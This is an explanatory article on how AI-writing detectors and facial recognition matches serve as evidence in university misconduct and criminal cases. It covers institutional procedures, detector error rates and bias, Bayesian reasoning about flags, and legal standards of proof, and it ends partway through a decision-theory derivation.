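# Automated Detection Tools as Evidence in Academic Misconduct and Legal Cases: Human Review and Standards of Proof

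## What happens between an automated flag and a judgement?

A detector is software that classifies a text, a recording, an image or a pattern of behaviour. Universities run detectors on essays to find those that a chatbot may have written, and police run them on photographs to find a suspect's face. The output is usually a score, such as a percentage of AI writing or a measure of how alike two faces are. A score above a threshold becomes a flag. The tool's maker or the institution chooses the threshold, so a flag means only that one of them has decided to treat scores that high as suspicious.

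A case passes through several stages between the flag and a judgement, in both universities and criminal courts. Different people make the decisions at these stages, and they do not all answer the same question.

### The route of a flagged essay

A high score for AI writing from Turnitin, a detector widely used at universities, gives the reader no source text to compare with the student's essay. The law firm Steptoe, in advice to American universities, contrasts this with older plagiarism checkers, which compare an essay with published material and earlier student papers, so a reader can put the two passages side by side. Text that a chatbot has just composed isn't in any such collection, so an AI detector looks for patterns, such as very uniform sentences, and reports a percentage. That percentage is not, in general, the probability that the student broke the rules. Turnitin stopped showing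 exact figures below 20% because of false flags in that range, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How accurate are AI detectors in academic misconduct cases*.

The person marking the essay normally makes the first decision. The next steps vary between institutions. The University of Oxford's *Student Disciplinary Procedure (Academic Cases)* (2026), in force since 1 September, is a detailed example. An Oxford marker takes the concern to the chair of the examination board, who examines the work. If the problem is small, the board can treat it as poor academic practice and deduct up to 10% of the marks. Otherwise the chair refers the case to the Proctors, the senior officers who oversee the conduct of examinations. The chair's decision is an early instance of human review, the examination of a flagged case by someone with the information and authority to reject the flag.

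For a referral, Oxford asks the chair for the Turnitin reports, an analysis of how serious the problem is, a marked-up copy of the essay, a clean copy, the student's signed declaration of authorship and the assignment instructions. The Proctors' Office sends incomplete referrals back.

The university should then tell the student in writing which rule they may have broken, explain why it thinks so, and hand over the evidence, including any detector's report. This guidance comes from *Complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct*, a note on lessons from casework by the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales.

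At Oxford, a caseworker in the Proctors' Office decides whether to investigate, and usually puts the allegations to the student in writing. The OIA expects universities to consider a range of evidence. They can ask for notes and drafts, compare the essay with the student's earlier work, look at the data stored in the file, or hold a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work. Any of this evidence may clear the student. Evidence against the student counts as corroboration only if it does not depend on the detector's output. After the investigation, a Proctor decides only whether to proceed with the case, based on whether there are reasonable grounds for believing that the student broke the rules.

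At Oxford, who decides a case depends on the likely penalty. In milder cases the student can agree to let the same Proctor decide, and more serious cases go to a panel of three. The university has the burden of proof, meaning it must prove the accusation. The OIA's *Good disciplinary procedures* states that students should not have to disprove an allegation. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. For universities it is normally the balance of probabilities, meaning the accusation must be more likely true than not. A student can also admit the breach and accept a proposed penalty without a hearing, but at Oxford that penalty cannot be expulsion or the loss of a degree.

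Oxford keeps the Proctor's view of the right penalty out of the panel's file. It ordinarily also withholds the student's disciplinary record until the panel has decided whether there was a breach. It has no similar rule for a detector's report, and could hardly have one, since the student needs to answer the report and the panel needs to weigh it. As a result, the panel normally sees the score that started the case.

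Oxford's lightest disciplinary penalties are a written warning or a lower mark. The more serious ones are a mark of zero with a compulsory resubmission, fines, a lower class of degree and suspension, and the most severe are expulsion and removal of a degree. At the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, instructors impose the lightest sanctions themselves, while suspension or expulsion requires a report from an investigating officer. The same penalty can affect one student much more than another. The OIA's *Academic disciplinary procedures* includes the example of a final-year student whose visa would run out before he could retake a practical exam the following year. He would have lost his degree under the ordinary resit schedule, so the panel let him retake the exam that summer.

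A student who loses can appeal inside the university. Oxford allows two weeks and assigns the appeal to someone from a separate pool from the disciplinary panel. The student has to show that the procedure was unfair, that the panel didn't give clear reasons, that the decision was unreasonable, or that there is important new evidence they had a good reason for not producing earlier. The case is not automatically heard again in full. Such appeals sometimes succeed. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown overturned an F for supposedly AI-generated work.

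Students in England and Wales then have 12 months to take their case outside the university by complaining to the OIA. In one case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), Turnitin flagged an international student's work, and the student went through a viva and a misconduct panel and was told to retake the module. The OIA found the student's complaint partly justified. Elsewhere, the case may go to a court, which usually considers whether the university decided properly rather than whether the student cheated. In January 2026, a New York court ruled for a student on that sort of ground in *Newby v. Adelphi University*, after a Turnitin score of 100%.

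### The route of a face match

When Turnitin flags an essay, the student's name is already on it. In criminal cases, police who run a facial recognition search often have a picture but no name, and the software provides their first lead on who the person is. Garvie (2023), writing for American defence lawyers, describes the output as a list of candidates that can be empty or run to hundreds of photographs. The officer who ran the search then picks the likely match, if there is one.

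A possible facial recognition match gives the investigator a lead. According to *Facial Recognition*, a question-and-answer page from the New York City Police Department, the department's specialists received 9,850 requests for comparison in 2019 and identified 2,510 possible matches, roughly one for every four requests. More than one reviewer looks at a candidate before it goes to the investigator. Even then, the department does not treat the match as sufficient for an arrest or a search warrant, and the investigator has to connect the person to the crime with other evidence.

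American police need probable cause to make an arrest, meaning a reasonable basis in fact for believing that this person committed the crime. If they want a warrant, a judge must agree that they have probable cause. The next steps differ from state to state. The Department of Justice's *The Federal System* outlines the steps in federal courts. The court may hold a detention hearing to decide whether the defendant waits in custody. At the charging stage, either a judge holds a preliminary hearing to decide whether there is probable cause, or a grand jury, a group of citizens who hear evidence in private, issues a formal accusation called an indictment. The department's *Steps in the Federal Criminal Process* adds that federal felony cases require a grand jury unless the defendant waives it, and that some states don't use one.

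Before a criminal trial, the lawyers can ask the judge to exclude evidence, including an automated match, so that the jury never hears of it. University procedures have no real equivalent of this stage. At Oxford, the same three-person panel receives the relevant documents and decides both how much weight to give a detector's report and whether the student is guilty. To convict a defendant in a criminal trial, the government must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt and, as the Department of Justice notes, the jury must be unanimous. A convicted defendant may be sentenced to prison and can appeal.

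The criminal route ends in a much stricter test than the university one, but a person can lose their liberty long before that test is applied. A detective in Fargo, North Dakota, received a face recognition match from police in neighbouring West Fargo and sought a warrant for Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, over a series of bank thefts. US Marshals arrested her in July 2025. She faced eight felony charges and spent nearly six months in jail before prosecutors dismissed all the charges on 24 December, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that Lipps has since sued, saying that she had never been to North Dakota and that she lost her home and her car while in custody. A student under investigation usually faces nothing comparable before the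 finding, although at Oxford an inquiry can delay the release of results.

### Three uses of a detector

On either route, a detector's output can be used in three ways. It can help someone choose whom to look at, support a finding as one piece of evidence among several, or determine the finding because the decision-maker has no other evidence of any weight.

Dartmouth College's inquiry into its provost, Santiago Schnell, is a fairly clear example of a detector result that only prompted an investigation. In August 2026 Semafor reported that the detector Pangram had classified a newspaper essay of his as entirely AI-written, and the student newspaper then found signs of AI in more of his writing, according to Entrepreneur's *This Ivy League Professor Used AI to Write an Article*. The faculty committee that investigated examined his university account with the chatbot Claude, his correspondence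 and a university laptop, and did not rely on detector scores. It concluded that he had failed to disclose AI help with one research paper but found no breach of the journal's rules in another. Schnell resigned. The case evidently led to a dispute about fairness, though not about the detector. His lawyer complains that he had no meaningful chance to present his side, while the committee says that he did not meet with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns*.

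The University at Buffalo allows a detector to support a finding, but it told the ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* that instructors need additional evidence of unauthorised AI use to meet its standard of proof, the preponderance of the evidence (the American name for the balance of probabilities). Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece about policing, offers a test for whether a detector is supporting a finding or making it. The test is what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects the person to the offence without the machine's suggestion. The account records would remain in the Dartmouth case, but there would be no such evidence in the Lipps case if her complaint is accurate.

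Letting the detector make the finding is risky even when its output is correct, because the output may establish only part of the accusation. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a Florida case in which a man took two photographs from a stranger's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the pictures through a face recognition system and arrested the stranger. The system had correctly identified him, but he had nothing to do with the messages. Essays raise the same problem in a milder form, since a chatbot may have written a sentence that the rules allowed it to write. Palmer (2026), in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*, finds that academics have no consensus on where acceptable help ends and dishonesty begins.

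Hardly anyone argues openly that a detector's score should decide a case. Turnitin tells universities not to use its AI score as the sole basis for action against a student, and Pangram advises teachers to look for corroborating evidence. Companies that sell detectors have an obvious interest in leaving the responsibility with the customer, but the ombudsman and many police forces take a similar position. Most of the disputes are therefore about outputs that were meant to pick out a case for attention but ended up deciding it. In July 2025 the OIA criticised universities that had relied too heavily on detection software to find students guilty, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025). The *Washington Post* found American police regularly making arrests on a face match alone, according to Biometric Update's *Problem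 with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongful-arrest suit proceed on the principle that an uncorroborated AI conclusion cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

A face recognition match meant as a lead can come to be treated as an identification without anyone deciding that it should be. Lipps alleges that the West Fargo police looked at the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, and that the Fargo detective then presented it as a positive identification. If she is right, the warning that the match was only a lead was lost between the two forces. Fargo denies this and maintains that its investigators also used other methods, but it concedes that it had no written policy on face recognition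 and gave no training of its own, as Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports. A written policy may not help much if it is vague. The American defence lawyers' association, NACDL, points out that most agencies call a match a lead but rarely define how much further evidence an officer must collect, or how independent of the match that evidence has to be.

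In universities, a flag can shift the burden of proof onto the student. In one case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), an international student had to attend a viva because of a Turnitin flag. The university gave the coursework a mark of zero, partly because the student had not shown a good understanding of it and partly because the student "had not shown that they had written the work themselves". Poor understanding is some evidence of misconduct, although the student blamed the long gap between submission and viva. The second reason amounts to asking the student to prove their innocence, which they had to do only because of the flag. The OIA found the student's complaint justified.

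## What does a detector's score say about one person?

An AI-text detector analyzes only the text of an essay, not the student's notes, drafts or browser history, so its score can reflect only how closely that text resembles a chatbot's. How much that resemblance counts against one student depends on how often the detector makes mistakes and how common AI writing is among the essays the university checks with it.

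### How a text becomes a number

Chatbots run on language models, programs that assign a probability to each possible next word. Some detectors run a student's essay through a language model and record the probability it assigned to each word the student wrote. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicted the essay, so an essay made up mostly of high-probability words has low perplexity. Chatbot text tends to have low perplexity, so these detectors treat predictable writing as a sign of AI.

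Other detectors use these probabilities in more elaborate ways. Binoculars, which Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested in *Style as a Confound*, compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same words. Many developers instead train a classifier, a program that adjusts itself on a large collection of texts labelled "human" or "AI" until it can separate the two groups. It is hard to find out why a classifier flagged a particular essay, because nobody specifies which features it should use and, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, the user sees only a label and a score.

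Raising a detector's threshold for flagging text reduces false flags, but the detector then misses more AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, set the thresholds of their experimental detectors so that each one flagged 1% of a collection of human-written abstracts.

Commercial detectors present their results in different forms that are not interchangeable. GPTZero estimates the probability that a text is AI-written, human-written or a mixture, labels it with the most probable category, and adds a confidence level of low, medium or high. Pangram gives a similar label without the confidence level, and Turnitin gives a percentage.

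In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines a biology essay that a detector labels "98% AI-generated". The number may be the share of sentences that look like AI writing, which doesn't show how reliably the detector classified each sentence. It may also be an internal score that the maker has rescaled to look like a percentage. Most readers would instead take it to mean a 98% chance that AI wrote the essay. Even a properly calculated probability is valid only for a mix of human and AI texts like the one the maker used to calibrate the detector. If half the calibration texts were AI-written, 98% would be too high for a class in which almost nobody used AI.

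### What a finished text can show

Schnell also sets out a mathematical limit on what any detector can do. He appears to be the former Dartmouth provost whose case began with a Pangram flag, so he has a personal interest in the question. His central result, however, is standard in statistical decision theory.

Imagine that every essay comes from one of two lotteries, a human one and an AI one. Each lottery gives every possible essay some probability of coming up. Suppose that half of all essays come from each lottery, and that a detector has perfect knowledge of both. Its best strategy is to assign each essay to the lottery that was more likely to produce it. It will still be wrong whenever the less likely lottery was the real source. Adding up those cases gives the lowest average error that any detector could achieve:

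lowest average error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV stands for total variation, a measure of how separate the two distributions are. It ranges from 0, when they are identical and no detector can do better than a coin toss, to 1, when no essay could come from both. At a TV of 0.9, even the ideal detector misclassifies 5% of essays. Better software can approach this limit but can't pass it, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to do so. Certainty that AI wrote a particular essay would require that no human could have written it, which is a very strong claim about ordinary prose.

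This argument rules out certainty, but detectors could still be useful. It gives no figure for TV, which could be very close to 1 for long, unedited chatbot essays. Longer texts can also contain more evidence, although the formula doesn't guarantee that the error falls to zero. Only tests can show how large the error is in practice.

A detector that separates human from AI text almost perfectly in one test may do badly on text from other writers or models. Human writing has no single distribution, and a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing carefully in a second language produce very different prose. AI text also changes with each new model and each way of prompting it.

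Schnell divides the inference from a detector's score to a finding of misconduct into four claims: that the text resembles AI writing, that an AI system produced it, that this student used the system, and that doing so broke the rules. Each claim after the first needs evidence in addition to what supports the previous one. A detector can help establish the first two at most.

Schnell's own article illustrates the difficulty. GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures for it and generated portions of the early drafts, and Schnell then rewrote most of the sections and corrected the mathematics. Neither "human" nor "AI" describes that history. Readers know about it only because he recorded it, and no detector could have recovered it from the finished wording. A viva can help here because it produces new evidence, and the examiner can choose each question based on the last answer.

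### How often detectors are wrong

The single accuracy figure that companies often advertise can be badly misleading. Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate, but according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), independent testing found it was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while telling customers it had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

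Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's final order, which the legal commentary site Mondaq dates to 28 August 2025, bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The order doesn't ban the product or set a minimum accuracy.

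An accuracy figure also combines false flags on human texts with missed AI texts. For an accused student, the false positive rate matters most, and it is most cleanly measured on texts from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The leading commercial detectors now flag very few such texts. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 5,000 abstracts published in a scientific journal between 2009 and 2018 through Pangram, and it flagged one. Allowing for chance, that result is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.11%.

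In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, GPTZero gave its high-confidence AI label to between 0.1% and 0.3% of essays, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1% as AI.

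These low rates depend on what the institution counts as a flag. If it also counts the "mixed" label and accepts GPTZero labels of any confidence, GPTZero's false positive rate rises to 1.0–1.6% per essay, and Pangram's to 1.4–2.8%.

A person's chance of being falsely flagged at least once also grows when a university checks their work repeatedly. Between 0.5% and 1.4% of the pre-ChatGPT applicants had at least one essay with GPTZero's high-confidence AI label, several times the rate per essay. A student may submit 40 pieces of work over a degree. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per piece, about 4% of innocent students would get at least one flag, if the errors were independent.

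Using several detectors also raises the chance of a false flag. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, each on the output of a different language model and each with a false positive rate of 1%. When they counted an abstract as flagged if any detector flagged it, they falsely flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts. A marker who tries one detector after another until one flags the text raises the chance of a false flag in the same way, on a smaller scale.

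Detector results are harder to interpret for newer texts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15. Of the 336 from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. The researchers don't know which of the recent authors used AI, so they can't tell how many of these flags are false positives. The lack of flags on the earlier abstracts suggests that AI use explains much of the increase, though changes in how people write could have contributed.

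Karr and colleagues regard the differences between subjects as a sign that the detectors' errors are uneven. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts. But it flagged no theology abstracts from the earlier period, so the subject's writing style can hardly explain the whole difference. Theologians may have used AI more. Pangram may also detect AI editing more easily in theology, since it flagged 92% of the theology abstracts and 74% of the chemistry abstracts that the researchers had an AI model polish.

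The results for polished abstracts are probably the most troubling for universities. The researchers asked a language model to rewrite each abstract to read better, a rough stand-in for the help that some universities allow. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts after the rewrite and 80% of the recent ones. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. When the model instead wrote a new abstract from the full article, Pangram flagged about 97% and GPTZero about 85%. A panel therefore can't tell from a flag whether a student used a chatbot to polish an essay or to write it. Because the model was asked for a rewrite rather than a grammar check, the figures for polished abstracts may be too high for students who only had their spelling corrected.

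A very high score doesn't necessarily mean a stronger case. When Karr and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of recent abstracts that Pangram flagged fell only from 15.8% to 14.9%, because few abstracts scored between those two values.

These results all concern two commercial products, and other detectors can be far worse. Park and colleagues tested 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents from an editing company, where one of the researchers works. Each pair contained a text by a non-native English speaker and a professional editor's revision of it. On the unedited documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rate ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for Log-rank, a simple word statistic.

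The extremes partly reflect the design of the test. The researchers converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a threshold of 0.5 for all of them. If a detector flags every human document at that threshold, the threshold is clearly too low or too high for that detector. The paper's tables also contain some inconsistent rates, such as both 88.3% and 75.8% for a detector called RADAR on unedited documents from the same period.

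Comparing the two versions of each document is more informative, because the same threshold applied to both. Professional editing cut the false positive rate of the detector MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. Each document kept the same author and content, so the detectors were responding to style, and in opposite directions. "An AI detector flagged it" is therefore hardly evidence for a panel until someone specifies the detector, its version and the threshold.

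Detectors also miss AI text, often at a much higher rate than they falsely flag human text. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors caught almost all AI text when trained on the model that produced it. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually still caught more than 85%, but the detection rate fell from above 99% to 3.8% at one change of model generation. Pangram missed most of the texts from that new model too. Rewriting AI text also lowers detection rates. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a student did not use AI, and a published detection rate can be out of date within months.

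### Bias against non-native writers

Much of the concern about false flags goes back to 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native English speakers for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a dissertation that includes the study.

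Perplexity explains much of the gap. Someone writing in a second language may use a smaller vocabulary and familiar constructions, which makes the text more predictable and lowers its perplexity. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Detectors of that period had other weaknesses too, and OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier in July 2023 because of low accuracy, according to the review *AI for scientific integrity*.

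Later studies disagree about whether the bias persists. Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its suggested minimum of 300 words, but the company was evaluating its own product. Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024) built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test, and found no sign that they disadvantaged non-native writers. Isley and colleagues found no difference in GPTZero's false positive rate for international applicants, or for those who had taken an English test.

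*The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review of research relevant to medical students, reports a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers across six experiments, against 3.2% for native speakers. Those figures are close to Liang's but far from those for current commercial products. A median over several experiments is also a poor guide to any particular detector's false positive rate.

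These findings are compatible if only some detectors are biased. For GPTZero, the admissions study is better evidence than the 2023 experiment because it used real essays and a recent version. But it covered only one competitive programme and produced so few false flags that a small bias would have been hard to see. A university using a different detector can't assume the result applies to that detector.

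An unbiased detector may still flag international students more often. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants in 2025, compared with 38.6% of domestic ones. Isley and colleagues attribute the gap to greater use of AI, which the programme prohibited. Where the rules allow students to polish their English with AI, the same pattern could lead to many more accusations against innocent students. The evidence on autistic writers is weaker. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake their style for AI.

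### From a flag to a probability

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written essays that it flags. A panel instead needs to know what share of flagged essays are AI-written. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, connects the two figures, but it also requires the base rate, the share of all essays that are AI-written.

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 10% are AI-written, and the detection rate is 80%. The detector flags 80 of the 100 AI-written essays. With a false positive rate of 2%, it also flags 18 of the 900 human ones. That makes 98 flags, of which 80, or 82%, are correct. With a false positive rate of 9%, it flags 81 human essays, which makes 161 flags, and only about 50% of them are correct. As a formula, with b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate:

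probability that a flagged essay is AI-written = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The likelihood ratio separates the detector's contribution from the base rate's. It is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, so 80% over 2% gives 40. Before the flag, the odds that an essay was AI-written were 1 to 9. The flag multiplies them by 40, which gives 40 to 9, or a probability of 82% again. With a false positive rate of 9%, the flag multiplies the odds by only about 9, making them roughly even.

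The table shows the probability that a flagged essay is AI-written for several base rates and false positive rates, with the detection rate fixed at 80%.

| Base rate | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 2% | False positive rate 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 45% | 15% |
| 10% | 99% | 82% | 50% |
| 50% | over 99% | 98% | 90% |

With a false positive rate as low as Pangram's on older texts, a flag is strong evidence of AI writing at any of these base rates. With a weaker detector, the chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on the base rate. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of AI essays and falsely flags 5% of human ones. Its flags are correct about 16% of the time when 1% of essays are AI-written, and 95% of the time when half are.

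The calculation changes if the rules allow some help from AI. Suppose that 100 of the 900 innocent students used AI to polish their essays, as the rules permitted, and that the detector flags half of those essays. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1% for the other 800, the detector would flag about 51 innocent students along with the 80 guilty ones, so only 61% of the flagged students would have broken the rules. The relevant false positive rate is the rate among all students who followed the rules, including those who used AI as permitted, and a test on texts from before ChatGPT can't measure it.

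Universities rarely know the base rate of AI use. Surveys depend on students being honest about something that may be against the rules. Detectors give only an indirect estimate, which depends on the product and on what counts as AI use. In the 2025 admissions cycle that Isley and colleagues studied, 46% of applicants had at least one essay with Pangram's AI label, while 76% had at least one that GPTZero labelled AI or mixed. The figure also changes quickly. By GPTZero's high-confidence label, it rose from 22% in 2023 to 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025.

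A university can't use the number of flags to work out how likely a flag is to be correct unless it already knows the detector's error rates for its own students. Suppose it knows only that the detector flagged 98 essays out of 1,000 and catches 80% of AI writing. If the false positive rate is 2%, then 10% of the essays are AI-written and 82% of the flags are correct. If the rate is 9%, only about 1% of the essays are AI-written and about 9% of the flags are correct.

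A base rate that is accurate for a whole course may be wrong for the essays a lecturer checks. It applies if the lecturer runs every essay through a detector. If the lecturer checks only essays that already look suspicious, the base rate among them is probably higher, provided that those suspicions are better than guesses.

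## How sure must the decision-maker be?

In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, an essay flagged by the better detector had an 82% probability of being written by AI. Whether 82% is enough depends on the decision. Opening an inquiry requires much less certainty than sending someone to prison. Lawyers in English-speaking countries usually distinguish five levels of certainty.

### The standards in ascending order

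Reasonable suspicion is the lowest standard. Under the US Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Terry v. Ohio*, police need it to stop someone briefly in the street. The officer must be able to point to specific facts, so a hunch isn't enough. In England and Wales, police can arrest someone on reasonable suspicion if the arrest is necessary. Universities have similar tests for starting a case. Under Adelaide University's *Academic Misconduct Procedure*, anyone with "reasonable grounds" can report a student, and an academic integrity officer then decides whether there is enough evidence to investigate. The procedure's published text still has bracketed blanks to fill in.

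Probable cause, which American police need for an arrest, is a higher standard. It still doesn't require the accusation to be more likely true than not, so police can lawfully arrest someone who is probably innocent.

The next standard, the balance of probabilities, is the usual one in civil courts and at most universities. Any probability above 50% meets it.

Clear and convincing evidence is mainly an American standard, used in civil cases with unusually grave consequences. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), for example, the US Supreme Court required it before a state could commit someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely against their will. Some American universities use it too. Federal regulations issued in 2020 let universities choose between this standard and the preponderance of the evidence in sexual harassment complaints.

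Proof beyond reasonable doubt, used in criminal cases, is the highest standard. Universities rarely use it, although the student-run honour system at the University of Virginia has.

Courts generally refuse to attach percentages to the two highest standards. Chief Justice Latham of the High Court of Australia wrote in 1938 that no mathematical scale exists for measuring degrees of conviction.

### Serious allegations in civil cases

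Civil courts often have to decide whether someone has done something disgraceful or criminal. Like a university panel considering expulsion, they face the problem that a 51% probability seems too low for a finding that could ruin a person's life. Courts in Australia, Canada and England have dealt with this in somewhat different ways.

The Australian answer comes from *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, the 1938 case in which Latham made his remark. Frederick Briginshaw wanted a divorce because he said his wife, Clarice, had committed adultery. The evidence was disputed conversations, with no written admission, and the trial judge said he did not know what to believe. He thought the probabilities might favour the husband if this were an ordinary civil case, but he refused the divorce because he was not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt.

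The High Court of Australia held that the criminal standard did not apply to adultery in a divorce case, but it let the refusal of the divorce stand. Justice Dixon's reasons became the leading statement of the law. He recognised only two standards, the civil and the criminal. Even under the civil standard, however, a tribunal must feel "an actual persuasion" that the event happened, which it cannot get from a "mere mechanical comparison of probabilities". What it takes to persuade a careful tribunal depends on how serious the allegation is, how unlikely the event was and how grave the consequences of the finding would be. For example, evidence good enough to settle which of two dates an admitted event took place on might not satisfy a prudent person that someone had done a serious moral wrong. For serious matters, Dixon wrote, "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences"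 should not be enough. He concluded from the trial judge's remarks that the judge had never actually come to believe in the adultery, so the husband failed on the civil standard as well.

The same court applied this approach to fraud in 1965. It required clear and cogent proof but kept the standard at the balance of probabilities, as Sterling Law's *Refjek v. Mcilroy (1965) 112 CLR 517* records. The principle is now in section 140(2) of Australia's Evidence Act, according to a note by Chris Nowlan.

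University of Adelaide's *Determining The Outcome*, guidance for staff who decide misconduct cases, takes an approach close to Dixon's. (The university has since merged into Adelaide University.) The standard is the balance of probabilities throughout, but serious findings and severe penalties need "highly probative evidence". The guidance rates a Turnitin report as more reliable than a marker's judgement about writing style, because the report is automated and impartial. That is reasonable for a plagiarism report, but not for an AI score, which gives the panel no source to check. The guidance also describes the test as being more sure than unsure that a student "may have breached" the policy, which a panel could satisfy while thinking the student probably didn't cheat.

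Canada's leading case, *F.H. v. McDougall*, was decided in October 2008. The plaintiff said that a supervisor at his residential school had sexually assaulted him in the late 1960s, when he was about ten, and he had told nobody until 2000. The trial judge believed him despite inconsistencies in his account. A majority of the provincial appeal court reversed her decision on the sexual assaults, saying that she had not tested the evidence as strictly as such a serious allegation required. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously restored her decision.

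Neyers (2008), in *Standard of Proof in Civil Litigation*, reproduces much of Justice Rothstein's reasoning. Rothstein wrote that there is only one civil standard and that judges must scrutinise the evidence carefully in every case, since requiring extra care in serious cases would imply less care in others. He also objected to an intermediate standard on practical grounds, because decision-makers can understand "more likely than not" but can't tell a 60% probability from a 70% one. He thought it would be odd, too, for a judge to conclude that an event probably happened and then treat it as not having happened. He did allow judges to consider how improbable an event was and how serious the allegations or consequences were, as long as the standard stayed the same.

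Canadian practice before 2008 gives his objection some support. According to the Military Police Complaints Commission's *Let's be clear about clear and convincing*, some adjudicators treated the civil standard as one that shifted with the case, others applied a separate standard between the civil and the criminal, and many did not make clear which they were using.

England had gone through a similar change a few months earlier. In 1995 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, had said that the more improbable an event was, the stronger the evidence for it had to be. The case summary *Evidence allowed* quotes the judgment as adding that this approach accommodates an "instinctive feeling" that courts should be surer before finding serious allegations proved. Lower courts could easily read this as setting a higher standard of proof for serious cases.

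The Lords rejected that reading in *Re B* in June 2008. The case concerned whether children were likely to suffer serious harm, which depended partly on allegations that a father had sexually abused his stepdaughter, as 4PB's *Re B (Children) (2008)* (2008) explains. Baroness Hale announced that the standard was "the simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less", as quoted in Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008). Neither the seriousness of the allegation nor the seriousness of the consequences changes the standard.

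Decision-makers in England still consider how improbable an allegation is, but as a matter of common sense. Hale's example was an animal seen in Regent's Park, which contains London Zoo. It is more likely to be a dog than a lion if it is on grass where people walk their dogs, but it may well be a lion if it is beside the lions' enclosure and the door is open. This is the base rate again. It gives little protection to a student on a course where many people use chatbots, because the accusation isn't improbable there, however serious it may be.

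In all three countries, an event's improbability can affect how much evidence is needed to prove it. They differ more on whether the consequences of the finding should matter. Dixon thought that grave consequences should make a tribunal harder to persuade, Hale thought they should not affect the standard, and Rothstein took a position between the two. New Zealand's highest court had recently kept a flexible civil standard in a dentist's disciplinary case. The legal blog post *Our ethos is different from yours* (2008) attributes this contrast to a more conservative bench.

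The English courts have since extended the simple balance of probabilities to other grave findings. In *R (on the application of Maughan) v HM Senior Coroner for Oxfordshire*, the UK Supreme Court held by three to two in 2020 that an inquest can find suicide on the civil standard (Jones, 2020). In 2023 seven justices held that the right to a fair trial doesn't require the criminal standard when a council seeks an injunction over gang-related drug dealing, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW.

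### Working out a threshold from the costs of error

Decision theory offers a way to calculate how sure a panel should be. Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the student broke the rules. Let W be the cost of a wrongful finding, and M the cost of a missed violation. If the panel finds against the student, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If it clears the student, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × M. Finding against the student is the less costly choice when

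(1 − p) × W < p × M

Adding p × W to both sides gives W < p × (W + M), and therefore

p > W / (W + M)

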